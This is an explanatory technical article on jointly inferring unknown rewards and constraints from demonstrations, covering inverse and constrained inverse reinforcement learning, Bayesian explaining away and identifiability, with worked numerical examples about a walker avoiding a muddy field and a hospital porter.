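# Inferring unknown rewards and unknown constraints together from demonstrations

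## What is being inferred, and why the reward is often not known

Joint inference of rewards and constraints means working out, from a record of behaviour, both what a person or machine was trying to achieve and which limits it kept to. Researchers in machine learning and robotics study it because they want machines to learn tasks from examples, and people who give examples rarely write down everything they want or every rule they obey. The person or machine whose behaviour is recorded is called the demonstrator. The record consists of trajectories, each of which is the full sequence of states and actions in one demonstration.

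A walker goes to the same village every morning and never crosses a certain muddy field, though the straight path runs through it. The walker may dislike mud, or the farmer may have closed the field. Either explanation alone would account for the detour, and both may be true.

The difference between a prohibition and a penalty matters when what was learned is applied in a new setting. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, give an example with two routes to a goal. The shorter route passes through a certain state and earns a reward of 10, while the longer avoids that state and earns 9. The demonstrator always takes the longer route. One learner concludes that the state is forbidden. Another concludes that entering it carries a penalty of slightly more than 1, say 1.5, which reduces the shorter route's reward to 8.5. Both conclusions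 reproduce the demonstrations. But if the longer route earns only 8 in a new setting, the first learner still takes it, while the second takes the shorter route because 8.5 is more than 8. If the state really is forbidden, the second learner has violated the prohibition. The opposite mistake is safer, but a learner that treats a penalty as a prohibition permanently gives up a useful route.

A dislike is specific to one demonstrator, but a prohibition may also apply to other people and other tasks. Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2020), in *Learning Constraints from Locally-Optimal Demonstrations under Cost Function Uncertainty*, argue for learning constraints separately because different tasks often need different objectives while the safety constraints stay the same. Some constraints do not carry over, however. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement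 Learning*, describe a generic model of cars with speeds up to 500 km/h and accelerations up to 12 m/s², and then one car on one road that never exceeds 100 km/h or 4 m/s². The speed limit is set by law and applies to everyone on that road, but the acceleration limit comes from the engine, and a car with a more powerful engine would not share it.

### Rewards, policies and constraints

The usual setting is a Markov decision process, a model of an agent that acts step by step. It has states, actions, and probabilities for the next state that depend only on the current state and action. A reward function assigns a number to each state and action, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. The agent seeks a policy that maximizes the expected discounted sum of rewards.

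Most work on inference defines the reward as a weighted sum of features, $w \cdot \phi(s,a)$. The features $\phi(s,a)$ are measurable properties of a state or action, and the reward weights $w$ represent how much the demonstrator likes or dislikes each one. Suppose a hospital porter can wheel a trolley through a ward in 10 minutes, passing close to two patients, or go round it in 15 minutes and meet nobody. With weights of −1 per minute and −4 per close pass, and no discounting, the route through the ward scores −18 and the route round it scores −15, so the porter goes round. If an analyst already knows the weight on minutes but has to infer the weight on close passes, the time term is the nominal reward, which is the part of the reward assumed known before inference starts.

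A constrained Markov decision process adds one or more cost functions to an ordinary Markov decision process, each with a limit on the total cost. Liu and colleagues distinguish hard from soft constraints by where this limit is set. A constraint is hard if its limit is the lowest achievable cost, usually zero, so the demonstrator never enters a state or takes an action in some set $C$, whatever the reward. Any higher limit makes the constraint soft. The limit then applies to the expected total cost, so a single trajectory may exceed it.

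Suppose the hospital allows trolleys through the ward on one trip in five, and this porter does not mind squeezing past patients at all. The ward route saves five minutes, so the porter takes it on exactly one trip in five. The constraint is active, meaning that it holds with equality and changes what the porter does. If the ward route had been slower, the same rule would have been inactive and had no effect on the recorded trips.

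The multiplier of a constraint is the penalty per unit of the constrained quantity at which an unconstrained agent could behave like the constrained one. Here it is five minutes per ward trip. The porter would always use the ward at a penalty of four minutes and never at six. At exactly five the porter has no preference, so using the ward on one trip in five is among the best policies, but so is using it every time. A reward with a built-in penalty therefore cannot always replace a soft constraint. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2023) proves more generally that in some constrained processes, every reward that could explain the demonstrator's behaviour also has best policies that break the constraint.

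A policy's occupancy measure is the discounted share of time the policy spends in each state-action pair. For any policy, expected reward and expected cost are weighted sums of these shares, so a limit on expected cost is a linear condition on them.

### Noisy demonstrators and degrees of belief

People do not always take the best route, so researchers commonly assume a noisily rational, or Boltzmann-rational, demonstrator, who chooses a trajectory with probability proportional to $e^{\beta R}$, where $R$ is the trajectory's total reward. When $\beta$ is zero, the choice is random, and as $\beta$ grows, the demonstrator gets closer to always choosing the best one. *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021) traces a related model to Ramachandran and Amir, who in 2007 applied the exponential rule to single actions, scored by their long-run value.

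With $\beta = 1$, the porter who dislikes close passes but is under no rule takes the ward route on about one trip in 21. Doubling the weight on close passes lowers this to about one in 60,000, and a hard constraint lowers it to exactly zero. Under this model, dislike and prohibition therefore differ in principle, because a disliked option always keeps some probability, but a strong dislike can make that probability far too small to detect in any record of realistic length.

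Bayesian inference uses such a model to calculate how probable each hypothesis is given the data. The prior is the probability of a hypothesis before the data, and the likelihood is the probability of the data if that hypothesis were true. The posterior, the probability of the hypothesis after the data, is proportional to their product. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) writes this out for rewards and notes that the posterior seldom has a closed form, so practitioners approximate it, often by sampling.

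When the constraint is also unknown, each hypothesis pairs one setting of the weights $w$ with one constraint $C$, and the result is a joint posterior over these pairs. Averaging over the constraint gives the marginal posterior of the reward, and averaging over the reward gives that of the constraint. The marginals omit the correlation between the two. Suppose half the belief is on "dislikes mud, field open" and half on "does not mind mud, field closed". Both marginals are then fifty-fifty, and multiplying them would assign a quarter of the belief to "does not mind mud, field open", which the daily detour has practically ruled out. Because of the correlation, seeing the walker splash happily through puddles elsewhere makes a closed field more likely, even without any new direct evidence about the field.

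### Two inverse problems and the one between them

Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward from demonstrations, assuming that constraints are absent or already known. In 2000, Ng and Russell gave two motives for it, which *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) quotes. They wanted to model how people and animals learn, and to obtain a reward that a machine could use to act well in the same domain. A reward is also a more compact description of behaviour than a full policy. Even without unknown constraints, demonstrations do not determine a unique reward. An all-zero reward makes every policy optimal, and *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that a noisily rational demonstrator's behaviour determines the reward only up to a potential, meaning state-dependent adjustments that leave the behaviour unchanged.

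Inverse constrained reinforcement learning instead takes the reward as known and infers the constraints. Control engineers pursue much the same aim under the name constrained inverse optimal control, usually with explicit equations for how the system moves.

These methods use the known reward to identify trajectories that would have been better than the demonstrated ones. If the demonstrator never took a better trajectory, that is evidence that it was prohibited. Without a known reward, the learner has no fixed standard for what counts as better, so this evidence is weaker. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning assumes in advance that there are no constraints, so it has to attribute the walker's entire detour to preference. Inverse constrained reinforcement learning, given a reward that counts only minutes, has to attribute the entire detour to a closed field, because that reward leaves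 out any other preference.

The joint problem lies between the two. Part of the reward may be known, as the nominal reward, but the rest has to be inferred from the same demonstrations as the constraint. Often many reward-constraint pairs then explain the behaviour equally well, or nearly so, and the posterior stays spread out along this set, called a ridge. More demonstrations of the same task may never shrink the ridge. A joint analysis therefore has to establish whether the reward and the constraint are each identified, meaning that unlimited data of the given kind would determine them uniquely.

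### How the reward came to be taken as known

Scobee and Sastry introduced the approach that later work followed. Their method starts from a model of the environment with a nominal reward and looks for the constraints that, once added, make the demonstrations most probable. The reward may be generic, such as "minimize time to the goal", or learned from an earlier recording of the same system. In an experiment with people walking around an obstacle, they learned the reward from people crossing the space when it was empty, then used it unchanged to detect the obstacle. This design is sound because the first recording cannot contain any reaction to the obstacle, but it requires a recording of the demonstrators from before the constraint came into force.

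Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2021), in *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, extended the approach to continuous, high-dimensional problems and gave the clearest defence of the assumption that the reward is known. They argue that most objectives have the form "do this task while not doing these other things", and that the first part is usually easy to write down. In their example, there are two bridges, with a lion on the shorter one. An expert who takes the longer bridge does worse by the stated reward, so the learner infers that it must avoid the shorter one. This inference assumes that the expert's only goal was to arrive quickly. An expert who took the longer bridge for its view would have produced the same demonstration even if there were no lion.

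Later work relaxed other assumptions but still took the reward as known. *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (2022) moved from hard constraints to soft ones. Papadimitriou, Anwar and Brown (2022), in *Bayesian Methods for Constraint Inference in Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the single best guess with a posterior over constraints, which helps with cautious planning. As Liu and colleagues describe the method, it samples a constraint set and a penalty for breaking it but keeps the reward fixed throughout. The posterior's spread therefore assumes that the reward is right, and with a wrong reward the posterior can concentrate on the wrong constraints.

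Liu and colleagues explain that researchers treat the reward as observable to make the problem simpler and more identifiable, because many combinations of reward and constraint can explain the same demonstrations. This assumption is convenient, but it is not evidence that the reward is known in practice. They call simultaneous inference "relatively unexplored" and warn that combining the two problems can greatly amplify the ambiguity already present in each.

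Earlier work had inferred parts of the objective together with constraints. In 2019, Park, Noseworthy and colleagues inferred subgoals along with constraints that apply only in one section of a demonstration. Chou and colleagues noted that a learner rarely knows the demonstrator's objective exactly, and recovered unknown parameters of the objective alongside the constraint. Lindner and colleagues called the requirement that the reward be known "often unrealistic and limiting". They gave the example of traffic, where drivers follow shared rules about keeping a safe distance, but each has a route and driving style that observers don't know.

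Recent papers still commonly assume that the reward is known. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) includes a known reward in its problem definition. Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, also assume that rewards are observable and that only the constraints and costs are hidden. In October 2026 Zhang, Chou and Chiu, in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, described the assumption as standard in inverse optimal control, listed it as a limitation of their work, and measured the effect of a slightly wrong reward.

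Zhang and colleagues' method relies on the slope of the reward at the demonstrated points. If the demonstrator could gain more reward by going further but doesn't, the method infers that a constraint prevents it. An error in the slope therefore causes an error in the inferred constraint. In one task, a simulated four-legged robot must keep the speed of certain joints below a limit. Policies trained on the learned constraint averaged 15.3 violations when the method used the true reward, and 89.4 when it used a neural network fitted to the reward's values. Fitting the network to the slopes as well lowered the average only to 67.0. In another task, where a simulated runner must not back up past a line, the averages were 54.3 with the true reward, 133.5 with the network fitted to values, and 51.1 with the network fitted to both, so fitting the slopes removed the whole increase. These tests were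 easier than the real problem because the networks were fitted to the true reward, which someone who has only demonstrations doesn't have.

Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, do not assume a fully known reward, which they consider one of the restrictive assumptions of earlier work. They estimate the preferences of several demonstrators together with the constraints they all share. In their test on a small grid, ten trajectories came from a demonstrator who prefers grass and ten from one who prefers rocks, and neither could enter water. The algorithm correctly marked the water as forbidden, but it also marked several ordinary tiles that neither demonstrator had any reason to visit.

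## Writing down a joint model, with a small case in numbers

An unvisited place, such as the ordinary tiles that Shah and colleagues' algorithm wrongly marked, is evidence of a prohibition only to the extent that the demonstrator would otherwise have gone there. That depends on what the demonstrator wanted. A joint model quantifies this for every combination of reward and constraint.

### The likelihood and the posterior

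The simplest case has deterministic dynamics, meaning that each action has one certain outcome, so choosing a sequence of actions amounts to choosing a trajectory. Let $R_w(\xi)$ be the total reward of trajectory $\xi$ under the weights $w$, and let $C$ be the set of forbidden states and actions. A noisily rational demonstrator then produces $\xi$ with probability

$$P(\xi \mid w, C) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{e^{R_w(\xi)}}{Z(w,C)} & \text{if } \xi \text{ avoids } C, \\[2mm] 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases} \qquad Z(w,C) = \sum_{\xi' \text{ avoiding } C} e^{R_w(\xi')}.$$

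The normalizer $Z(w,C)$, or partition function, makes the probabilities of the allowed trajectories add up to one. Scobee and Sastry used this formula with a fixed reward, so their normalizer varied only with the constraint. Shah and colleagues let it vary with both the reward and the constraint. The formula omits the rationality parameter $\beta$ because doubling $\beta$ has the same effect as doubling every reward, so it can be absorbed into the scale of the reward.

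For a set $D$ of $N$ demonstrations, each a fresh and independent choice, Bayes' rule gives the joint posterior:

$$P(w, C \mid D) \;\propto\; P(w, C) \prod_{i=1}^{N} P(\xi_i \mid w, C).$$

An analyst can calculate this exactly by hand for six pairs, but not for continuous weights and every possible subset of a large map.

Some versions score single actions instead of whole trajectories. *Inferring Task Goals and Constraints using Bayesian Nonparametric Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Park, Noseworthy and colleagues, 2019) gives each action a probability proportional to $e^{\alpha Q}$. Here $Q$ is the value of taking the action and then behaving as well as the constraint allows, and $\alpha$ expresses confidence in the expert's skill. This likelihood depends on both the subgoal and the local constraint. Scoring single actions also makes incomplete recordings usable. Papadimitriou and colleagues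 could infer constraints from partial trajectories and even isolated state-action pairs.

When outcomes are partly random, the trajectory formula is wrong because it treats a lucky outcome as something the demonstrator chose. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations* (McPherson, Stocking and Sastry, 2021) replaces it with a likelihood that uses only what the demonstrator could know at each step. It also forbids an action only if the chance of entering a constrained state exceeds some tolerance. Suppose the walker's detour follows the edge of the muddy field, and the walker slips into the mud one morning in ten. A rule that allowed no chance of mud would forbid the detour too, but a tolerance of 0.25 permits it while still forbidding the path through the field.

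In a test on a simulated grid with the same slip rate and tolerance, the algorithm received 100 demonstrations. The first five constraints it added were real. The sixth was false and lay on the boundary of the area the demonstrations covered. The algorithm missed real constraints beyond that boundary.

### How much evidence an avoided area provides

Let $p_w(C)$ be the probability that a demonstrator with weights $w$ and no constraint would enter $C$. This is the share of the unconstrained normalizer that comes from trajectories entering $C$. Forbidding $C$ removes exactly that share:

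$$Z(w,C) = Z(w,\varnothing)\,\bigl(1 - p_w(C)\bigr).$$

A trajectory that avoids $C$ keeps its numerator $e^{R_w(\xi)}$ while its denominator shrinks, so its probability grows by a factor of $1/(1-p_w(C))$. If none of the $N$ demonstrations enters $C$, forbidding it therefore raises their log-likelihood by

$$-N \log\bigl(1 - p_w(C)\bigr).$$

This is the evidence for the constraint. It depends on the weights $w$, so the demonstrations alone don't determine how much evidence there is. When outcomes are random, McPherson and colleagues derive a ratio $F$ that replaces $1-p_w(C)$. They compute it for all candidate constraints in the same backward pass that computes the unconstrained behaviour.

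The gain is never negative, so a learner that only maximizes the likelihood will forbid everything the demonstrations did not touch, as Scobee and Sastry point out. They suggest limiting the candidates to a library of plausible constraints, or penalizing large constraint sets. Their algorithm adds one small constraint at a time and stops when the next one improves the fit too little.

In a Bayesian model, the prior sets how much evidence is needed to infer a constraint. Suppose each tile of a map has a prior probability of 0.1 of being forbidden, so the prior odds are 9 to 1 against. With the reward and the other tiles held fixed, an unvisited tile becomes more likely forbidden than not only when forbidding it yields a gain in log-likelihood above $\log 9$, or about 2.2. If an unconstrained demonstrator would step on the tile once in a thousand trips, reaching that gain takes about 2,200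 demonstrations.

Real constraints can go undetected for the same reason. In one of Scobee and Sastry's simulations, the agents travelled from the bottom left of a grid to the bottom right, and diagonal moves up and to the left were forbidden. The algorithm did not find this constraint from 100 demonstrations, because agents heading right would almost never make such a move anyway.

### The muddy shortcut

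The walker from the opening example has two routes. The short one crosses the field and has a return, or total reward, of $-1-w$, where the positive number $w$ is the walker's dislike of mud and $-w$ is the weight on mud. The detour has a return of $-3$. Without a prohibition, the short route is better if $w$ is below 2 and worse if it is above 2.

The analyst considers dislikes of 0, 2 and 6, each with prior probability 1/3. Independently of the dislike, the field is closed ($c=1$) with probability 0.5 and open ($c=0$) otherwise. The walker takes the detour on each of five mornings.

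If the field is open, the probability of a detour on any one morning is

$$\frac{e^{-3}}{e^{-3}+e^{-1-w}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{\,2-w}}.$$

If the field is closed, that probability is 1 for every value of $w$. Each of the six pairs has a prior probability of 1/6, and observing the five detours changes these probabilities as follows.

| Dislike $w$ | One detour, if open | Five detours, if open | Posterior: open | Posterior: closed | Posterior: total |
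|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.119 | 0.000024 | 0.000006 | 0.2535 | 0.2535 |
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.031 | 0.0079 | 0.2535 | 0.2614 |
| 6 | 0.982 | 0.913 | 0.2315 | 0.2535 | 0.4850 |
| Total | | | 0.2395 | 0.7605 | 1 |

The probability that the field is closed has risen from 0.5 to about 0.76. An analyst who assumed that the walker does not mind mud would use only the first row and get 0.99998 from the same data. All of the extra certainty comes from the assumption about the reward. Methods that take the reward as given use a single row of such a table. In the row for $w=6$, the probability of a closed field is only 0.52.

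The columns lead to different conclusions about taste. If the field is open, the walker almost certainly hates mud, because the probability of $w=6$ is 0.97. If the field is closed, that probability stays at its prior value of 1/3. Every walker must then take the only remaining route, so the choice is no evidence about taste, however many mornings it is repeated.

### Two causes of the same detour

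Dislike and prohibition were independent in the prior, but after five detours the correlation between $w$ and $c$ is about −0.53, because either one could explain the detours. If the analyst learns from another source that the walker hates mud, the probability of a closed field falls from 0.76 to 0.52. If a neighbour reports that the field is open, the probability of $w=6$ rises from 0.49 to 0.97.

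Statisticians call this explaining away. Pearl and Russell (2010), in *Bayesian Networks*, illustrate it with a wet pavement, which makes both rain and a running sprinkler more likely. Learning that the sprinkler is on then makes rain less likely again.

People appear to weigh the two causes in a similar way. In *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior*, Tan and Ong (2019) told 200 participants about someone leaving a tray on a restaurant table and someone dropping paper in the street. Some participants estimated how norms and desires affect such actions. Others estimated how likely a norm or a desire was, given the action. Tan and Ong compared the second group's answers with the predictions of several Bayesian models.

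For littering, the answers correlated at 0.93 with a model in which norms affect both desires and actions. The correlation was 0.77 for a model with only desires and 0.46 for one with only norms. For the tray, the desire-only model and the full model both reached 0.94, so the evidence that both causes are needed comes mainly from the littering scene.

The participants also expected people's desires to differ depending on whether a norm existed, whereas the muddy example assumed the two were independent. When the field is closed, a detour is equally likely however much the walker dislikes mud, so the prior on $w$ in the closed column doesn't affect the posterior probability of a prohibition. Only the distribution of dislikes among walkers who are free to cross affects it. An analyst who thinks closed fields make people dislike mud can change the closed column's prior and still get 0.76.

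Several possible prohibitions can also be alternative explanations for the same behavior, and approximations that ignore this can give badly wrong answers. Suppose the walker is known to be indifferent to mud, and two separate rules might block the shortcut, one closing the field and one closing the lane that leads to it. Each has a prior probability of 0.1. Either rule would explain the five detours, so the joint posterior gives each a probability of about 0.53. An analyst who tests each rule as if it were the only one would give each a probability of 0.9998.

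Oldenburg and Tan (2024) ran into this problem on a larger scale in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*. Their simulated learner watched three experienced agents gather apples and clean a river for 300 steps, and kept a separate probability for each of 68 candidate norms. With five norms in force, the learner identified 83% of them, but only 32% of the norms it accepted were real. With one norm in force, only 6% of the norms it accepted were real.

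Part of the cause was that some rules overlapped. Because the learner kept a separate probability for each rule, it could not explain one away when another already accounted for the behavior. The learner also inferred a nonexistent ban on moving when the river was more than 55% dirty. The river never got that dirty because the agents cleaned it regularly. Oldenburg and Tan call such cases "accidentally fulfilled prohibitions".

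### More mornings on the same path

Repeated observations should eventually distinguish dislike from prohibition, but this can take a long time. A walker with $w=6$ crosses an open field on about 1.8% of mornings, so each detour multiplies the odds that the field is closed by only 1.018. Raising the odds from even to 20 to 1 takes about 165 detours. For a walker known to be indifferent, two detours are enough. When $p_w(C)$ is small, the required number is about 3 divided by $p_w(C)$, since $\log 20$ is close to 3.

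When the dislike is unknown, the first few detours rule out the indifferent walker, and later ones raise the probability of a closed field slowly. That probability is 0.65 after one detour, 0.76 after five, 0.78 after ten, 0.88 after fifty and 0.98 after 165. Mornings when the detour is much more inconvenient would separate the hypotheses faster than additional ordinary mornings.

These figures assume that the walker makes a new choice each morning. If the walker chose the route years ago and now follows it out of habit, five detours count as only one choice, and the probability is 0.65 no matter how long the record is.

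Some algorithms ignore repetition by design. Shah and colleagues decide whether to add a constraint by comparing the average gain per demonstration with a threshold, which they say usually ranges from 0.01 to 2. Averaging keeps the threshold comparable across datasets of different sizes, but it also means that the number of demonstrations, $N$, no longer counts as evidence. For the walker with $w=6$, forbidding the field gains 0.018 per detour. A threshold of 0.01 would mark the field as closed and a threshold of 0.05 would leave it open, however many detours the walker makes. Shah and colleagues warn that if the threshold is too low, the algorithm can treat a tile that the experts merely disliked as forbidden.

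A single crossing, even one recorded by mistake, gives every pair with a closed field a probability of exactly zero. Scobee and Sastry therefore require every demonstration to obey the constraints to be learned. A model could instead assume that walkers break the rule on, say, 1% of mornings, whatever their taste. After five detours, the probability that the field is closed is then 0.75, and a crossing on the sixth morning lowers it to 0.47.

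### Changing the priors

Averaging over the dislikes gives the total evidence for a closed field, known as the Bayes factor:

$$\text{Bayes factor} = \frac{1}{\sum_w P(w \mid c=0)\,\bigl(1-p_w(C)\bigr)^N}.$$

The posterior odds of a closed field are the prior odds multiplied by this number. With the equal prior on 0, 2 and 6, five detours give a Bayes factor of about 3.2, which is weak evidence even though the behaviour never varied. If only one field in ten is closed, the prior odds are 1 to 9 and the posterior probability is 0.26. After the same five mornings, one analyst can be fairly confident of a prohibition and another fairly confident that there is none, depending on how common each thinks closed fields are.

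The prior on the reward matters just as much. Suppose the analyst puts 0.9 on $w=0$ and 0.05 on each of the other values, which resembles the usual practice of treating the reward as known, with a small allowance for error. The Bayes factor then rises to about 21, and the probability of a closed field to about 0.95. Nearly all the remaining doubt comes from that allowance. If the field is open, the probability of $w=6$ is again 0.97, even though its prior was only 0.05.

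Adding a more extreme dislike has the reverse effect. With an equal prior on 0, 2, 6 and 10, the probability of a closed field after five detours is 0.67. A walker with $w=10$ would cross an open field only about once in 3,000 mornings, so repeated detours are weak evidence against this explanation. After 165 detours the probability is still only 0.80, compared with 0.98 when the list stopped at 6. An analyst who stops the list at a convenient value therefore settles much of the question before seeing any data. The largest plausible dislike needs support from other evidence, such as how far people go to avoid mud where they know every path is open.

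### The demonstrator's assumed rationality

All the numbers so far assume $\beta=1$. For other values, the probability of a detour past an open field is $1/(1+e^{\beta(2-w)})$. The next table repeats the calculation for five detours with the original priors. Its last column gives the approximate number of detours needed to move from even odds to 20 to 1 when the dislike is known to be 6.

| $\beta$ | Probability that the field is closed | Probability of $w=6$ if it is open | Detours needed |
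|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.97 | 0.33 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 0.84 | 0.94 | 24 |
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.97 | 165 |
| 2 | 0.74 | 0.97 | 8,900 |

The evidence for a prohibition is strongest when we assume the walker is erratic. At $\beta=0$ the walker ignores the rewards and chooses each morning as if by tossing a coin. If the field is open, five detours in a row then have a 1-in-32 chance, however much the walker dislikes crossing. A closed field therefore explains the detours far better, and they reveal nothing about taste. As $\beta$ grows, a strong dislike becomes enough to prevent every crossing, so repeated detours lose their value as evidence for a prohibition.

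Assuming too much noise can therefore make a prohibition look proven when it is not. Suppose the walker has $w=6$ and a true $\beta$ of 2. After 24 detours, an analyst who knows $w$ but assumes $\beta=0.5$ will report odds of about 20 to 1 that the field is closed, when the correct odds are still almost even.

Standard methods nevertheless treat $\beta$ as a fixed parameter for overall noise, as *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) explains for learning from people's comparisons. That paper instead varies $\beta$ with the expected reliability of each piece of feedback. An analyst of demonstrations can also treat $\beta$ as unknown. With equal prior probabilities on $\beta$ values of 0.5, 1 and 2, the probability of a closed field is 0.78, but each extra unknown adds another possible explanation for the same detours.

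In ordinary reward inference, a wrong $\beta$ is often harmless because the learner is free to rescale the whole reward. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that a wrong $\beta$ is equivalent to a rescaled reward. For example, an expert who is twice as consistent as the learner assumes behaves like an expert with the assumed consistency and a reward twice as large.

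In the muddy shortcut, the nominal reward fixes the cost of the extra distance, so an error in $\beta$ affects only the estimate of dislike. If the true $\beta$ is 2 and the analyst assumes 1, a walker who crosses an open field and does not mind mud will look to the analyst exactly like one with $w=-2$. With enough mornings of data and a wide enough range of weights, the analyst will conclude that this walker enjoys mud.

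## Checking what the demonstrations can separate

Recording more mornings would settle whether the muddy field is closed, because a noisy walker who is free to cross it will eventually do so. Other questions about rewards and constraints can't be answered with any number of demonstrations. If two reward-constraint pairs give every trajectory the same probability, their likelihoods are equal on any record, so the odds between them stay at their prior value. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* explains that, for rewards alone, no estimator can tell apart two rewards that lead to the same policy and the same distribution of trajectories. An analyst can look for such pairs before anyone records a demonstration.

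### A limit that behaves like a penalty

Soft constraints produce such pairs routinely. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study a demonstrator who solves

$$\max_{\mu}\; r^\top \mu - f(\mu) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \Psi^\top \mu \le b.$$

Here $\mu$ is the demonstrator's occupancy measure, $r$ lists the reward of every state-action pair, each column of $\Psi$ lists the costs for one constraint, and $b$ holds the limits. The regularizer $f$ penalizes policies that concentrate on a few actions. If $f$ is the negative entropy of the policy, an unconstrained demonstrator follows the same exponential rule as the walker.

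The equivalence between limits and penalties needs two conditions. The regularizer must be strictly convex, which guarantees a single best policy, and at least one policy must strictly satisfy all the limits. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that the constrained demonstrator then behaves exactly like an unconstrained one with the reward $r - \Psi\xi$, where $\xi$ contains the multipliers.

Without a regularizer, a soft limit and a penalty are not equivalent. For the porter who used the ward on one trip in five, a penalty equal to the multiplier made breaking the rule as good as keeping it. The same noise that slowly reveals a closed field removes this tie, and so makes a soft limit impossible to distinguish from a penalty.

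Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour work through an example in which a noisy demonstrator repeatedly chooses between an action with reward 0 and an action with reward 2. Without constraints, the demonstrator would take the better action with probability $e^2/(1+e^2)$, or about 88% of the time, but a rule caps that probability at 75%, so the observed odds are 3 to 1. An analyst who ignores the rule will infer a reward gap of $\log 3$, or about 1.10, instead of 2. The difference of 0.90 is the multiplier on the cap. A demonstrator with a true gap of 5 would behave the same way under this cap, but the multiplier would be 3.90. An analyst who knows the cap can therefore learn only that the gap is at least 1.10.

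If the cap is also unknown, a long record with a share of 75% has two kinds of explanation. Either the gap is exactly 1.10 and any cap is at 75% or higher, or the cap is exactly 75% and the gap is 1.10 or more. If the analyst starts with independent uniform priors on the cap and on the share the demonstrator would choose freely, the probability that the cap is active stays at one half no matter how many choices the record contains.

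Knowing how people write rules can help here. Suppose the analyst gives even odds to "no cap" and "a cap at exactly 75%", perhaps because the organisation likes round numbers. If the demonstrator takes the better action in exactly 750 of 1,000 choices, the probability of a cap rises to about 0.89, because a demonstrator with no cap would rarely land so close to 75%. This evidence comes entirely from the analyst's prior belief about which limits are plausible.

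### All the rewards that fit

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour describe the full set of rewards that would make an observed occupancy measure $\mu$ optimal under known constraints:

$$\mu \text{ is optimal for } r \iff r \in \partial f(\mu) + \mathcal{U} + \mathcal{C}(\mu) + \mathcal{E}(\mu).$$

The term $\partial f(\mu)$ is the slope of the regularizer at the observed behaviour. With entropy regularization, it is the logarithm of each action's probability, up to a constant. In the capped example, the logarithms of 0.75 and 0.25 differ by 1.10.

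The set $\mathcal{U}$ contains the potential-shaping adjustments, $\eta(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\eta(s')]$, where $\eta$ is any function of the state and $s'$ is the next state. They resemble paying a traveller for every metre of descent and charging the same for every metre of climb. The traveller earns the same extra amount on every route between the same two places, and so has no reason to change route. On a map with 100 locations and four actions, the reward consists of 400 numbers, and potential shaping leaves 100 of its dimensions undetermined.

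Every active constraint adds more ambiguity through $\mathcal{C}(\mu)$, the cone of non-negative combinations of the active constraints' cost columns. Because the multipliers cannot be negative, this ambiguity runs in only one direction, as with the gap of "at least 1.10". Inactive constraints add nothing. $\mathcal{E}(\mu)$ lets the reward of any unused state-action pair fall by any amount. This last term disappears under entropy regularization because every action then has a probability above zero.

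These limits also apply when there are infinitely many states. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves, for unconstrained problems with general state and action spaces, that behaviour determines the reward only up to potential shaping and changes in places the demonstrator has no chance of visiting.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) classifies sources of data by which changes to the reward would leave the data the same. For a noisily rational demonstrator's policy, these changes are potential shaping and any reallocation of reward among an action's possible outcomes that doesn't change the action's expected reward. A perfectly optimal demonstrator provides less information, because the behaviour shows which actions are best but not by how much. Recorded trajectories also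 provide no information about rewards in unreachable places, such as a closed field. This is why the probability of $w=6$ stayed at 1/3 in the closed column of the muddy example.

Skalse and colleagues point out that ambiguity is harmless if every reward that fits the data gives the same result in the intended use. In the capped example, gaps of 1.10, 2 and 5 all give a predicted share of 75% as long as the cap remains. Without the cap, the predicted shares are 75%, 88% and 99%.

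*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) extends this work to cases where the assumed model of the demonstrator is wrong, but leaves environments with constraints to future work.

### A rank test, if the costs are known

Restricting the reward to a few features can remove the ambiguity. Let $r = \Phi w$, where the columns of $\Phi$ are the features. Let $P$ be the matrix of transition probabilities, and let $E$ be the matrix that assigns each state's value to all of its actions. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour combine potential shaping and constraint costs in one matrix, $\Xi = [E - \gamma P,\ \Psi]$. With a known regularizer such as entropy, the reward is identified exactly if

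$$\operatorname{rank}[\Phi, \Xi] = \operatorname{rank}\Phi + \operatorname{rank}\Xi.$$

In words, no reward that the features can express, other than zero, may equal a combination of potential shaping and constraint costs.

Suppose the hospital limits trips through the ward. The porter's weight on minutes is known to be −1, but the porter's dislike of close passes, $k$ per pass, is unknown. The ward route takes 10 minutes with two close passes, and a courtyard route takes 15 minutes with none. Across these routes, the numbers of passes are $(2,0)$ and the ward costs are $(1,0)$. The number of passes is twice the ward cost on both routes, so the test fails.

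The test succeeds if we add a corridor route that takes 12 minutes and has one close pass. In the order ward, corridor, courtyard, the passes are $(2,1,0)$ and the ward costs are $(1,0,0)$. With a single decision, potential shaping only adds the same constant to all three routes, and no constant plus a multiple of the ward costs equals $(2,1,0)$.

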